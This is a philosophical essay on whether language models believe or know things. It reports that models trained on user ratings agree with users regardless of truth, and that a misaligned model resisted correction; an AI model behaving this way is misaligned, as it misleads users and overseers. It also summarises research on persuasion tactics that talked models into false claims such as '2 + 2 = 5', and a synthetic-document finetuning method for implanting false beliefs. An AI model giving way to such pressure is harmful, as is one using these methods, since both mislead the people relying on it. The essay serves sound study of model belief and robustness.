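Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, defends the related view that what someone believes depends entirely on facts near the surface, not on the deep structure of the brain. These surface facts include thoughts and feelings as well as behaviour. On this view, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be inclined to say so, refuse to wear them, recoil at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. He compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert is just having the tendency to act and feel that way, so a creature with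 a very different brain could be one too.

Suppose two friends, Trina and Jordan, act, feel and reason the same way about dungarees, although their brains work quite differently. Schwitzgebel argues that if "belief" applied only to Trina's state, we would soon want a word for what the two have in common, because that is what we need to know when buying them presents. This is a good reason to use "belief" for the shared pattern if we want to predict what people will do. But someone who wants to know what caused a particular remark may care about how Trina's brain works differently from Jordan's.

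Schwitzgebel thinks that conscious experience is part of the pattern, so a system without any could be a borderline believer at best. For robots and language models he therefore proposes the term "belief\*", which leaves consciousness out. To have the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France, a model must, among other things, consistently write this when asked directly and often write it when it is relevant to another question. His paper is partly a response to Krzysztof Posłajko, an anti-realist about belief. Schwitzgebel says Posłajko should welcome superficialism but could be less of an anti-realist. Anyone who thinks beliefs can be causes has to be a realist about them, since something unreal can't cause anything.

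### Can a pattern cause its own instances?

Suppose that a model's belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris consists in a tendency to write "Paris" after hundreds of prompts, including "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". Saying that the model wrote "Paris" after this prompt because of its belief then seems close to saying that it wrote "Paris" because it tends to. Similarly, a wet week consists of rainy days, so we wouldn't say that it rained on Tuesday because the week was wet.

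A defender can reply that a tendency is more than a record of past behaviour. A glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and its fragility helps to explain why it breaks. A belief could likewise help to explain a model's answer through a program explanation, while the machinery inside the model produces the word. Schwitzgebel's remark that brains are responsible for people's patterns of behaviour fits this reply. The reply makes belief causally relevant, but in the weaker of Jackson and Pettit's two senses.

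The pattern alone can't establish the stronger claim that the answers have a common cause. A network with one mechanism per landmark and a network that has memorised each prompt separately could give the same answers to every possible prompt. A superficialist would have to say that both have the belief, or at least the belief\*, although only the first has a common cause behind its answers.

No real model could memorise every sentence that someone might write about the Eiffel Tower, so correct answers to new and varied prompts are evidence of a shared mechanism. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence, because separate mechanisms that learned from the same accurate text would also agree on true answers. Suppose a model gives the wrong city for an obscure tower in 10% of its answers. If five answers came from independent mechanisms, the chance of all five being wrong would be 1 in 100,000, and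 the chance of all five naming the same wrong city would be smaller still. If they came from one shared mechanism, the chance of all five naming the same wrong city could be as high as 1 in 10. A shared mechanism would therefore be a much better explanation for five such answers, unless the mistake was in the training text.

### Answers that shift with the wording

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models have the stable tendencies to act that belief and desire require. One of their main examples of representation is Othello-GPT, which other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

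Interpretivists also need evidence about action, because they attribute beliefs and desires together. A system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs describe how the world would have to be for those actions to succeed. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that producing text can count as action, since a person who did everything through text could still have beliefs. They also point to coding agents, language models that can edit files and run programs. These agents divide a task into parts, test their code and revise the plan when a test fails. It seems natural to say that an agent reran a test because it believed it had fixed the bug. However, users set the goals, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour may reflect a mix of tendencies rather than one coherent set of aims.

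Goldstein and Levinstein take the threat of instability most seriously. Murray Shanahan and others have observed that slightly rewording a question can greatly change what a model does. If a model placed the tower in Paris after one wording and in Lyon after another, no single belief would account for both answers.

One possible reply is that every session creates a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. The agent that plays chess with you today wants to win and has no interest in the poetry another agent wrote for you yesterday. On this view, a belief could explain several answers in the same conversation. But the view does not explain why thousands of separate agents all say the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, unless we appeal to something they share.

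Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the shifting answers. The model would then sometimes write what it doesn't believe. Outputs alone can't confirm this, because almost any set of answers fits some combination of beliefs and a wish to please. Evidence from inside the model could help, but instability is a problem there too, because it is doubtful whether a representation is a belief if it doesn't reliably guide behaviour across prompts.

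*Deflating Deflationism* warns against concluding too much from failures. A failure counts against an ability only if no other explanation of the failure is as good. The paper imagines a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, which would give the tutor reason to suspect that the student had memorised the answers. But models' trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" has another explanation, which is that they receive tokens rather than letters. People make odd mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the question should have said Noah.

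The Moses question also shows that someone can have a belief that isn't guiding her answer. Something similar seems to happen when models answer an old riddle. A boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on the boy says, "that boy is my son". Models reliably answer that the surgeon is the boy's mother, but some have given the same answer to versions in which the mother died. This suggests that they may have solved the original riddle by recalling a memorised answer, though it doesn't show that they can't reason.

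According to *Deflating Deflationism*, facts about a model's training or mechanism make a belief explanation unnecessary only if they provide a better rival explanation. "It was trained to predict the next token" fits every possible output equally well, so it doesn't predict any particular one. The habit of writing "Paris" after "city of" is a more serious rival because it makes a specific prediction, that a model with only this habit would also place the Colosseum in Paris.

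### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Researchers who have found a representation in a model still have to work out what kind of mental state, if any, it belongs to. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes are too crude for this. Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. Accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer planning her client's defence might accept that he is innocent without believing it.

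Accepted claims can influence output, cover many subjects and fit together reasonably well, so a representation could come close to meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions without being a belief. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts. To distinguish them, researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and see which changes the model's answers. They would also need to observe the model in many contexts to find out whether its beliefs are fragmented, with different sets guiding it in different conversations.

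Friedman and Duede draw a lesson from research on weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Scientists first studied the fish with signals that covered the whole body. They later watched the fish catch prey and realised that such signals were mostly communication from other fish, and that prey produced much narrower ones. When they tested the fish with narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. A language model's natural environment is conversation, and Friedman and Duede propose varying the model's training and standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it receives.

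They are right that researchers need behavioural evidence to decide which state they have found. But a state that turned out to be acceptance rather than belief could still cause an output. "It wrote 'Paris' because it treated the tower as being in Paris" might be true even if "believed" were the wrong word. Behaviour also can't replace internal evidence, since a model's answers don't directly show whether they have a common cause.

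DeVita would rather avoid psychological words altogether. He thinks interpretivism attributes mental states too freely, such as a desire to clean the flat to a robot vacuum cleaner, and that words such as "believe" suggest a similarity between computers and living minds. His alternative is the "cognitive graph", a diagram of how a system gets from a query, through its stored information, to an output. The system has a K-state, the counterpart of knowledge, if it returns a single true answer with certainty. In a B-state, the counterpart of belief, it attaches a degree of certainty from 0 to 1. In a D-state, the counterpart of desire, it ranks the possible answers according to some goal and returns the best one.

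These labels don't imply that a model is conscious or identify what caused its answer. A graph indicates that the model drew on stored information, but not which internal state led to the answer, and DeVita leaves it to experimenters to connect his states with real ones. Being in a K-state also requires much less than knowledge does, because a model that was right only by luck could be in one.

### The same weights, opposite claims

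A chatbot will normally say no if asked whether the Sun goes round the Earth. If a user tells it to answer as Aristotle, it may say yes. Its weights haven't changed, so "the model believes that the Earth goes round the Sun" can't explain both answers unless we also mention the role it is playing.

Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that role-play is a better way to understand chatbots than attributing human-like mental states to them. In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out the persona selection model on Anthropic's alignment blog. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, summarise it as the claim that a model constantly identifies the persona that best suits the context, because its original training made it tend to take on the character of whoever wrote a text. The usual helpful assistant would then be one persona among many.

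This idea can be written as a sum over personas:

Pr(answer | prompt) = Σ Pr(persona | prompt) × Pr(answer | persona and prompt)

Suppose there are only two personas. Aristotle says that the Sun goes round the Earth 95% of the time, and the assistant says so 1% of the time. If an ordinary prompt has a 0.1% chance of producing Aristotle, the chance of this answer is about 1%. If an instruction to play Aristotle raises his chance to 98%, the chance of the answer rises to about 93%. All of the increase comes from the change of persona, because each persona is as likely to give this answer as before.

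An attribution of belief therefore has to say whose belief it is:

| Subject | What has to stay the same | What the belief could explain |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A representation that lasts through changes of persona | Why thousands of separate conversations place the tower in Paris |
| The persona | The answers given whenever the model adopts it | Why "Aristotle" puts the Earth at the centre each time |
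| The conversation | The answers until the conversation ends | Why later answers fit earlier ones |

Chalmers offers a cautious way to talk about all three. As DeVita recounts, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that belief, whether or not it genuinely has it. Chalmers holds that quasi-beliefs can still explain some of what beliefs explain. The Aristotle persona would have the quasi-belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, since attributing it predicts what the persona says. DeVita finds such explanations hollow, and they do seem incomplete as causal explanations. When an actor playing Macbeth says that he sees a dagger, Macbeth's belief makes sense of the line, but the actor says it because he has learned the part. If a model plays Aristotle in a similar way, the cause to look for is a representation of what Aristotle thought, rather than a representation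 of the Sun as going round the Earth.

### What changes when a model plays Darwin

Sturgeon and colleagues investigated whether adopting a persona changes what a model represents as true or only what it writes. Their 15 personas were ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. They ran most of the experiments on Llama 3.3 70B.

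The design depends on two sets of false statements. "Era-believed" statements are ones that the person being role-played would probably have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. "Era-false" statements are on similar topics, but the person would have rejected them. Each persona had 120 statements of each kind. If role-play only made a model treat falsehoods as more plausible, both sets should move towards "true" on a truth probe. If the model took on Darwin's worldview, the era-believed set should move much further.

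The researchers produced the personas in four ways:

- Prompting: they described the character and told the model to stay in role.
- Examples: they gave it up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, without the name.
- Fine-tuning: they trained it further on 300 answers in character.
- Character training: they trained it more deeply, using a written account of the character's voice and worldview and then the model's own descriptions of itself in character.

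For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The examples in this case were harmful medical advice.

They scaled the probes so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also ran two behavioural tests, in which they inserted a false claim into the conversation as if the model had already made it. They then either challenged the claim or asked a question whose answer depended on it. These are the results for Llama:

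| Training | Shift towards "true" | Kept the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a persona | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The shifts are not strictly comparable. The 0.12 for character training seems to be how much further era-believed statements moved than era-false ones, while the 0.05 is how far era-believed statements moved. The 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, while the behavioural figures for that model cover 13 kinds of statement, including harmless ones.

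The fine-tuned models gave answers about their identity that fitted the persona 98.4% of the time. But falsehoods that the era believed averaged only 0.43 on the probe's scale, compared with 0.86 for truths that the era accepted. Training had changed the average for these falsehoods by just 0.05, so most of the 0.43 was there already, probably because old scientific errors sound plausible. The models often withdrew a false claim while staying in character.

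Prompting lowered the probe's readings for every kind of statement, including obvious truths, but it lowered them less for era-believed statements than for era-false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues describe this as protecting the persona's beliefs, and they found it with all four methods. It doesn't mean that the model came to represent the aether as real. The effect also doesn't depend entirely on the right persona. The difference between era-believed and era-false statements was 0.88 on an unscaled measure when the researchers gave Llama 32 facts about the person's life, and it was still 0.67 when they gave it facts about other people's lives.

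Another probe distinguished era-believed statements from era-false ones with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost unrelated to the truth direction. So the activations carry information about what people of the time believed, separately from information about what is true. We would expect this if a model playing Darwin wrote about the aether because it represented Darwin's contemporaries as believing in it. To confirm that explanation, researchers would have to change this information and see whether the persona's claims also changed.

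The truth probe's readings weakly predicted whether the fine-tuned models would keep a claim when challenged. The chance rose from about 7% for statements one standard deviation below the average reading to 27% for those one standard deviation above it. The correlation was only 0.21, so the readings accounted for about 4% of the variation. In the misaligned model, the readings for individual statements showed no such connection. That model also defended harmless falsehoods at high rates, which suggests a general tendency to resist correction more than belief in those particular claims. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it.

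Character training more plausibly gave the model itself some of the persona's beliefs. The trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, and it usually reasoned from the era's mistakes as if they were true. For Llama, the era-believed statements moved further towards "true" than the era-false ones on every version of the probe, but the difference was 0.04, 0.20 or 0.39 depending on whether the researchers retrained the probe or recalibrated its scale. Character training changes the weights, so a belief in the aether that explained the trained model's answers would not be one the original model had while playing Darwin.

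## Whether "knows" explains more than "believes" when the subject is a language model

Williamson's burglar could lose his belief about the diamond at any point during the night. A model that answers "Paris" in one word has almost no time to lose a belief, but it has more in a long conversation, where the user can challenge the answer at every turn.

### A burglar test for chatbots

Suppose a model correctly gives Brest as the location of a little-known lighthouse, but the user keeps insisting that it is in Bordeaux. Repeating "Brest" until the user stops arguing is the counterpart of searching all night.

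One model might have learned the location from many independent texts. Another might have got it from a mistake, because it represents the lighthouse's designer as having worked only in Brest. When the user points out that he also built lighthouses near Bordeaux, this model gives up its answer, like the burglar who leaves after looking under the bed. The counterpart of Williamson's claim would be:

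Pr(keeps the answer | knows) > Pr(keeps the answer | believes truly without knowing)

Nobody seems to have published a test of this inequality for language models. The inequality adapts Williamson's argument, and the experiments that bear on it were designed for other purposes.

For both the burglar and the chatbot, a state that exists at the start might explain what happens much later, after evidence that could undermine it has come in. But the burglar can lose his belief during the night, whereas a chatbot's weights stay the same throughout a conversation. Whatever it has stored about the lighthouse is still there after it says "Bordeaux", and in a new conversation it would probably say "Brest" again. In Chalmers's terms, the model still has its dispositional belief, though its occurrent judgement may have changed.

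What a burglar finds when he searches a house for a diamond depends partly on whether the diamond is there. A chatbot without a search tool gets new information only from the user, who could object to a true answer and a false one in the same words. The truth of an answer therefore makes less difference to whether the model keeps it. It can still make a difference if the user looks for contradictions, because a false answer will usually conflict with more facts than a true one.

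Finally, the people whose ratings shape a chatbot's training seem to prefer answers that agree with them, whereas nothing in the house rewards the burglar for giving up. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) cites research by Sharma and others, which found that models trained on such ratings tend to agree with the user's stated position, whether or not it is true. A model may therefore drop an answer without any change in its belief-like state.

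### Giving up "2 + 2 = 4"

Sokol and colleagues wanted to know whether models have core beliefs, meaning commitments on which so much else depends that people protect them even when they can't answer an objection. They tried to talk models into five false statements: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The user in these conversations applied four kinds of pressure:

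- Epistemic: arguing that the model only repeats patterns from its training data and so doesn't know what it claims to know.
- Relational: appealing to friendship, partnership or trust.
- Concession exploitation: turning the model's earlier admissions against it.
- Meta-argumentative: criticising the way the model argues instead of discussing the claim.

None of this is evidence that the Earth is flat. The researchers counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement, but not if it admitted uncertainty while still affirming the truth.

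Every model gave way on at least one path. Older models usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough. Some newer models resisted these appeals but gave way when the user argued that they could have no real knowledge. The most resistant gave way when the user described the models' own debating tactics to them.

The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted it as a failure if the model failed even once, so the results show that models can give way but not how often they do. Nobody tried the same script on people. Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that a model explicitly framed as hypothetical, but they acknowledge that some models might have been playing along without saying so.

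If language models know anything, they presumably know that 2 + 2 = 4. Knowledge therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep an answer, but Williamson doesn't claim that it does. He compares knowledge with true belief that isn't knowledge, and the study can't test that comparison because it has no group of answers that the models believed truly without knowing.

The study does show that talk about knowledge can affect what a model writes. The newer models conceded that their confidence was only a product of their training, then treated this as a reason to withdraw the particular claim. A person could instead grant that she can't refute the sceptic and still say that the Earth is round. Once a model has written that it doesn't really know something, those words are part of the text it is continuing and can influence its next answer, whether or not they are true.

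### How to give a model a false belief

To find out whether truth helps a model keep an answer, researchers need false beliefs that the model acquired in much the same way as its true ones. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to produce such beliefs. They chose 24 false facts of four kinds:

| Kind | Example | Conflict with what the model has already learned |
|---|---|---|
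| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Conflicts with reports of recent events |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible, but conflicts with technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Conflicts with basic science or history |

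For each false fact, the researchers used a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true, including background and consequences. They then compared three ways of getting a model to accept the fact. The simplest was prompting, for which a Claude model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions and the researchers used the one that worked best. Another was AlphaEdit, an editing method that works on the same principle as ROME.

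The third method, synthetic document finetuning, imitates the way a model learns facts in the first place:

1. A language model thinks of types of document, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, invents ideas for each type, writes the documents and then revises them. All of them take the false fact for granted.
2. The researchers put a short marker at the start of each document, which they don't train the model to predict, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these steps, the model tends to bring up the false fact in unrelated conversations.
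3. They train the model to predict the text of 40,000 invented documents, each about 500 tokens long, and 40,000 web pages.

The invented documents for one fact came to about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to generate. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, with one false fact at a time.

### Testing how deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the models used the false facts in other tasks. For the false fact that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompting and invented documents both did well on these tests, except with the egregious facts, while editing mostly failed.

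The two successful methods, prompting and training on documents, produced different results in robustness tests. The researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, or asked them to find the mistake in a passage that contained the false fact. They also had a second model argue against the false fact for four turns, pointing out contradictions. Prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while models trained on the documents usually kept it and often tried to persuade the second model.

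In a test of a reasoning model on six false facts, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it endorsed them. The model switched between endorsing and rejecting a false fact partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still gave 450°F as the temperature to use.

A model could pass some of these tests by pretending to believe the false fact. To check this, the researchers told an unmodified model to pretend that a false fact was true. It answered ordinary questions as if the fact were true, but was much worse at keeping up the pretence when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. They also created situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. For the subtle facts and those about events before the training data ended, the pretending model based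 its answers on the false fact much less often than the trained model did. So the trained model doesn't seem to have been pretending.

The models' acceptance of egregious facts stayed brittle. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When models had to choose between complete descriptions of the true world and the false one, neither prompting nor document training produced much acceptance of egregious facts. Across all 24 facts, the probability that the model gave to the false answer before training accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how well the training worked on most measures.

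Standard truth probes usually classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false, except when the falsehoods were egregious. They did the same for prompted models, which often dropped the falsehoods under pressure, so a probe classifying a claim as true doesn't show that the model's belief in it will last.

In a stricter test, the researchers used document training to teach 20 false facts and 20 true ones to Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained probes on these and 20 facts left out of that training, holding out one subject each time for testing. The probes identified most of the false facts as false, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Their success on the others needn't mean that the model disbelieved those facts, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than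 ordinary web pages do. Slocum and colleagues conclude that document training often, but not always, produces genuine belief.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to get the same result by training a model to accept facts that appear in its prompt, with 200 to 500 documents per fact. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the resulting models resisted several turns of push-back less well than models each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

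### When a false belief is as firm as a true one

A model that defends baking cakes at 450°F through four turns of debate can't be doing so because it knows the right temperature, since 450°F is wrong. This doesn't refute Williamson, who can accept that some false beliefs are very firm. If 40,000 forged documents had convinced his burglar that there was a diamond in the house, the burglar would probably search all night for a diamond that never existed. But whatever keeps such a belief in place can do so even when the belief is false, so it doesn't require knowledge.

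The most direct comparison would subject matched true and false facts to the same debate. Slocum and colleagues didn't do this, but in their closest experiment, the model appeared to find a web page through a search tool. If the page gave a detailed account of the truth, trained models often dropped the false fact. If it gave a detailed account of the falsehood, the unmodified model often dropped the truth. The two effects were similar in size for most kinds of fact, so true beliefs were not noticeably firmer under this kind of pressure.

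The difference between knowledge and mere true belief can affect how long a model keeps its answer under challenge only if that difference leaves some trace in the training text. Suppose two companies train identical models on identical text about the lighthouse in Brest. One company's text came from people who had visited the lighthouse, and the other's came from people who made up its location and happened to be right. The two models end up with the same weights, so they will respond identically to every challenge, even though at most one of them knows where the lighthouse is.

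In practice it usually would. Well-founded claims are more likely than guesses to appear in many independent texts that fit together. Slocum and colleagues studied why their method works, and their results suggest that these features matter more than the authority of the source. Documents that agreed with each other and stated the fact clearly produced stronger beliefs, and varied documents made the model better at using the fact in indirect tasks. Whether the claims were attributed to famous institutions, invented ones or none made no clear difference. Even a warning at the top of every document that its contents were false weakened only the egregious beliefs.

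Truth still seems to matter indirectly. The egregious facts were brittle because they conflicted with much of what the model had already learned, most of which was true. True claims rarely have this problem because they agree with the model's other beliefs, but a plausible falsehood can agree with them too.

### What truth adds to robustness

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 confident answers from a model. She calls an answer robust if the model gives it consistently across separate conversations, wordings and languages and relies on it in related tasks, and fragile otherwise. She labels the answers before challenging any of them, because if "robust" only meant "survives challenge", it would not explain why robust answers survive.

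| Answers | Number | Kept when challenged | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust and true | 700 | 630 | 90% |
| Robust and false | 50 | 44 | 88% |
| Fragile and true | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Fragile and false | 150 | 57 | 38% |

The model keeps 84% of its true answers and 51% of its false ones, so truth appears to make a large difference. But truth adds only two percentage points among the robust answers, and the same among the fragile ones. Once the researcher knows that an answer is robust, finding out that it is true tells her almost nothing about whether the model will keep it:

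Pr(kept | robust) = 89.9%

Pr(kept | robust and true) = 90%

Robustness nearly screens off truth. The remaining two points might arise because users can find slightly better arguments against false answers.

Suppose also that the model knows all 700 answers that are both robust and true, and has only a mere true belief in the 100 that are true but fragile. The counterpart of Williamson's inequality then holds by a wide margin, 90% to 40%. The correlations with keeping the answer are as follows:

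| Description of the answer | Correlation with keeping it |
|---|---|
| The model believes it truly | 0.32 |
| The model knows it | 0.47 |
| The model believes it robustly | 0.53 |

Knowledge predicts better than true belief, as Williamson would expect. Robust belief predicts better still, because it also covers the 44 false answers that the model keeps. This resembles Magnus and Cohen's argument about the visitor at the door, except that here the researcher can identify robust beliefs in advance.

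Nobody has measured these proportions in a real model. Researchers could do so with a version of the experiment by Slocum and colleagues in which they implant true and false facts that were equally plausible to the model beforehand, use equally varied documents for both, and challenge both in the same way. A large gap between the results for true and false facts would count against the claim that robustness is what matters, unless the challengers had better arguments against the false ones.

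### How truth can make a belief robust

A defender of knowledge can reply that so many of the beliefs may be robust because they are true. In the example, 87.5% of the true answers are robust, compared with 25% of the false ones. If the false answers were robust as often as the true ones, the model would keep about 82% of the false answers instead of 51%. The difference in robustness therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap in how often the model keeps true and false answers.

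A language model's true beliefs could be more robust than its false ones because independent texts tend to agree on the truth. If a lighthouse stands in Brest, maps, guidebooks and sailors' memoirs will put it there, even if their writers never consulted each other. Training on each of these texts adjusts the model's weights in the same direction. Mistakes are usually more varied. One writer might put the lighthouse in Bordeaux and another in Nantes, so neither error gets much support. Popular myths are an exception, because many writers copy them from each other, and they could easily produce robust false beliefs.

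On this account, the lighthouse's location causes the texts to agree, their agreement makes the model's belief robust, and the robust belief survives the user's objections. Robustness then screens off truth only because it is an intermediate step. Truth is still a cause, just as a full tank in London is still a cause of a car reaching Edinburgh, even though the car covers the last few miles on whatever petrol is left. The forged documents used by Slocum and colleagues show that text can make a belief robust even when the facts did not produce the text, which is consistent with this account.

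This supports only a limited conclusion, however. The cause of the model's answer is where the lighthouse stood when people wrote about it. If a model keeps naming a minister who has left office, it no longer knows who the minister is, but it answers as firmly as it did before she left, and for the same reason.

Knowledge has a better claim than belief to explain why a model answers correctly across many questions. If we learn only that a model has firm beliefs about where 1,000 lighthouses are, we have no reason to expect most of those beliefs to be true, as we would if we learned that it knew where they were. The statement that a model knows where lighthouses are implies that its beliefs are connected to the facts by more than luck, and this connection explains why it answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The statement also supports predictions about other lighthouses, which a list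 of the model's true beliefs would not.

A critic could give the same explanation without using "knows", by saying that the model's beliefs came from reliable texts. This description is more informative because it identifies how the beliefs are connected to the facts, but it is less general, since a model could instead have learned the lighthouses' locations from satellite photographs. Which description is better depends on whether someone wants to explain the success of this model or of any system that gives correct answers about lighthouses.

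### What would count as knowledge in a model

How much "knows" explains depends on what the word means. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) found inconsistencies and gaps in how language model researchers use it. They adapted standard definitions from philosophy to language models and suggested ways to test for each. They also surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists about which definitions they preferred and whether language models can really know things.

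Some familiar ideas about what knowledge adds to belief would require quite different tests:

| What knowledge adds to belief | A possible test | What it might help to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Compare the answer with the facts | Why this answer was correct |
| Good reasons | Remove the information that supports the answer and see whether the answer changes | Why the model can defend it with relevant arguments |
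| Safety, so that the belief could not easily have been false | Train more models on different samples of the same text and see whether they agree | Why the model is right about many similar questions |

If knowledge is only true belief, as in Ying and colleagues' model of the treasure-chest players, it explains very little about persistence that robust belief doesn't. In the invented example, truth alone contributed two percentage points.

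Good reasons are harder to assess, because a model can usually write a justification for what it has said, even when the claim is false. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on invented documents cited details from those documents to defend the falsehoods. The test is whether the supporting information helped to produce the answer, so Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it applies here too.

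Safety is the most useful of these for explaining success. A researcher could test for it by training 20 models, each on a different half of the available text. If 19 of them give Brest as the lighthouse's location, the original model's answer doesn't depend on which pages it happened to receive. If only 8 of them do, it probably does. But models trained on forged documents would also agree with each other, and if the forgers had accidentally hit on the truth, the models' answers would all be correct. The researcher would therefore also need to vary how the documents came about.

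Williamson rejects definitions of this kind, but he could still treat these tests as evidence of knowledge. Researchers would then need to explain how knowing something, rather than merely passing all the tests, affects a model's behaviour.

### Recognising a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions in a model's activations that detect whether it recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about. These directions affected whether the chat version of the model refused to answer, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders on the version without chat training. They suggest that chat training adapted a mechanism the model already had.

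Certain attention components often carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its next word. The directions disrupted the attention of these components. So a signal about recognition can affect whether a fact reaches the answer, as well as whether the model refuses.

Ferrando and colleagues think a language model's signal that a name is familiar might be a form of self-knowledge. That signal is not the same as knowledge of the fact in question, though it is natural to say that the model answered because it knew or refused because it didn't. A footballer's name might appear in thousands of match reports, none of which mentions where he was born. If the signal stops the model from declining a question about his birthplace, the model may confidently name the wrong town.

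In that case, the model would have answered because it recognised the name, not because it knew. The same explanation would hold when the model gets the right town. As in Molyneux's burglar cases, the inner state works the same way whether or not the model has knowledge.

If the signal is usually right, though, it can help explain why a model mostly answers the questions it can answer correctly and declines the others. To explain this pattern, we have to mention the connection between the signal and what the model can recall. If an equally strong signal responded to names at random, the model would refuse just as often but make many more mistakes.

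### Saying "I don't believe it"

If people should say only what they know, as Williamson has argued, then knowledge also helps to explain what they say. G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both parts of the sentence could be true. The usual explanation is that speakers who assert the first part present themselves as believing or knowing it, and the second part denies this.

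Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that," attributed to a speaker called Robin. The models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than contradictions, as people do. When Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance of the whole sentence rose by 53 percentage points for models that wrote out their reasoning first and by 40 for models that didn't. For ordinary sentences, it rose by 6 and 15 points respectively.

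The researchers then asked the models what Robin would likely say in various situations. In one, engineers' reports show that a glass walkway is safe, but she looks down and believes that it isn't. A rule that people should assert what their evidence supports would allow her to say that it is safe, while a rule that they should assert what they believe would require her to say that it isn't. Most models' predictions fitted the rule about belief better than the rule about evidence.

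Another result counts against taking this as evidence that the models understand assertion as an expression of belief. When Zheng and colleagues asked which situations could have led Robin to say the paradoxical sentence, many models accepted situations in which, by their own predictions, she would not have said it. Writing out their reasoning made this inconsistency more common. Some models named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about certain sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

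A model can apply a rule about belief to Robin even if no belief of its own controls what it asserts. The experiments also used only sentences of the form "but I don't believe it", so they don't show whether models treat knowledge as a requirement for assertion. Ferrando and colleagues' results suggest a more direct experiment. Researchers could change a model's signal that a name is familiar and see whether it then states the lighthouse's location outright, adds that it doesn't really know, or declines to answer. If its response changed even when it could still recall the location, the cause would be whether it registered the name as familiar, not whether it knew the answer.
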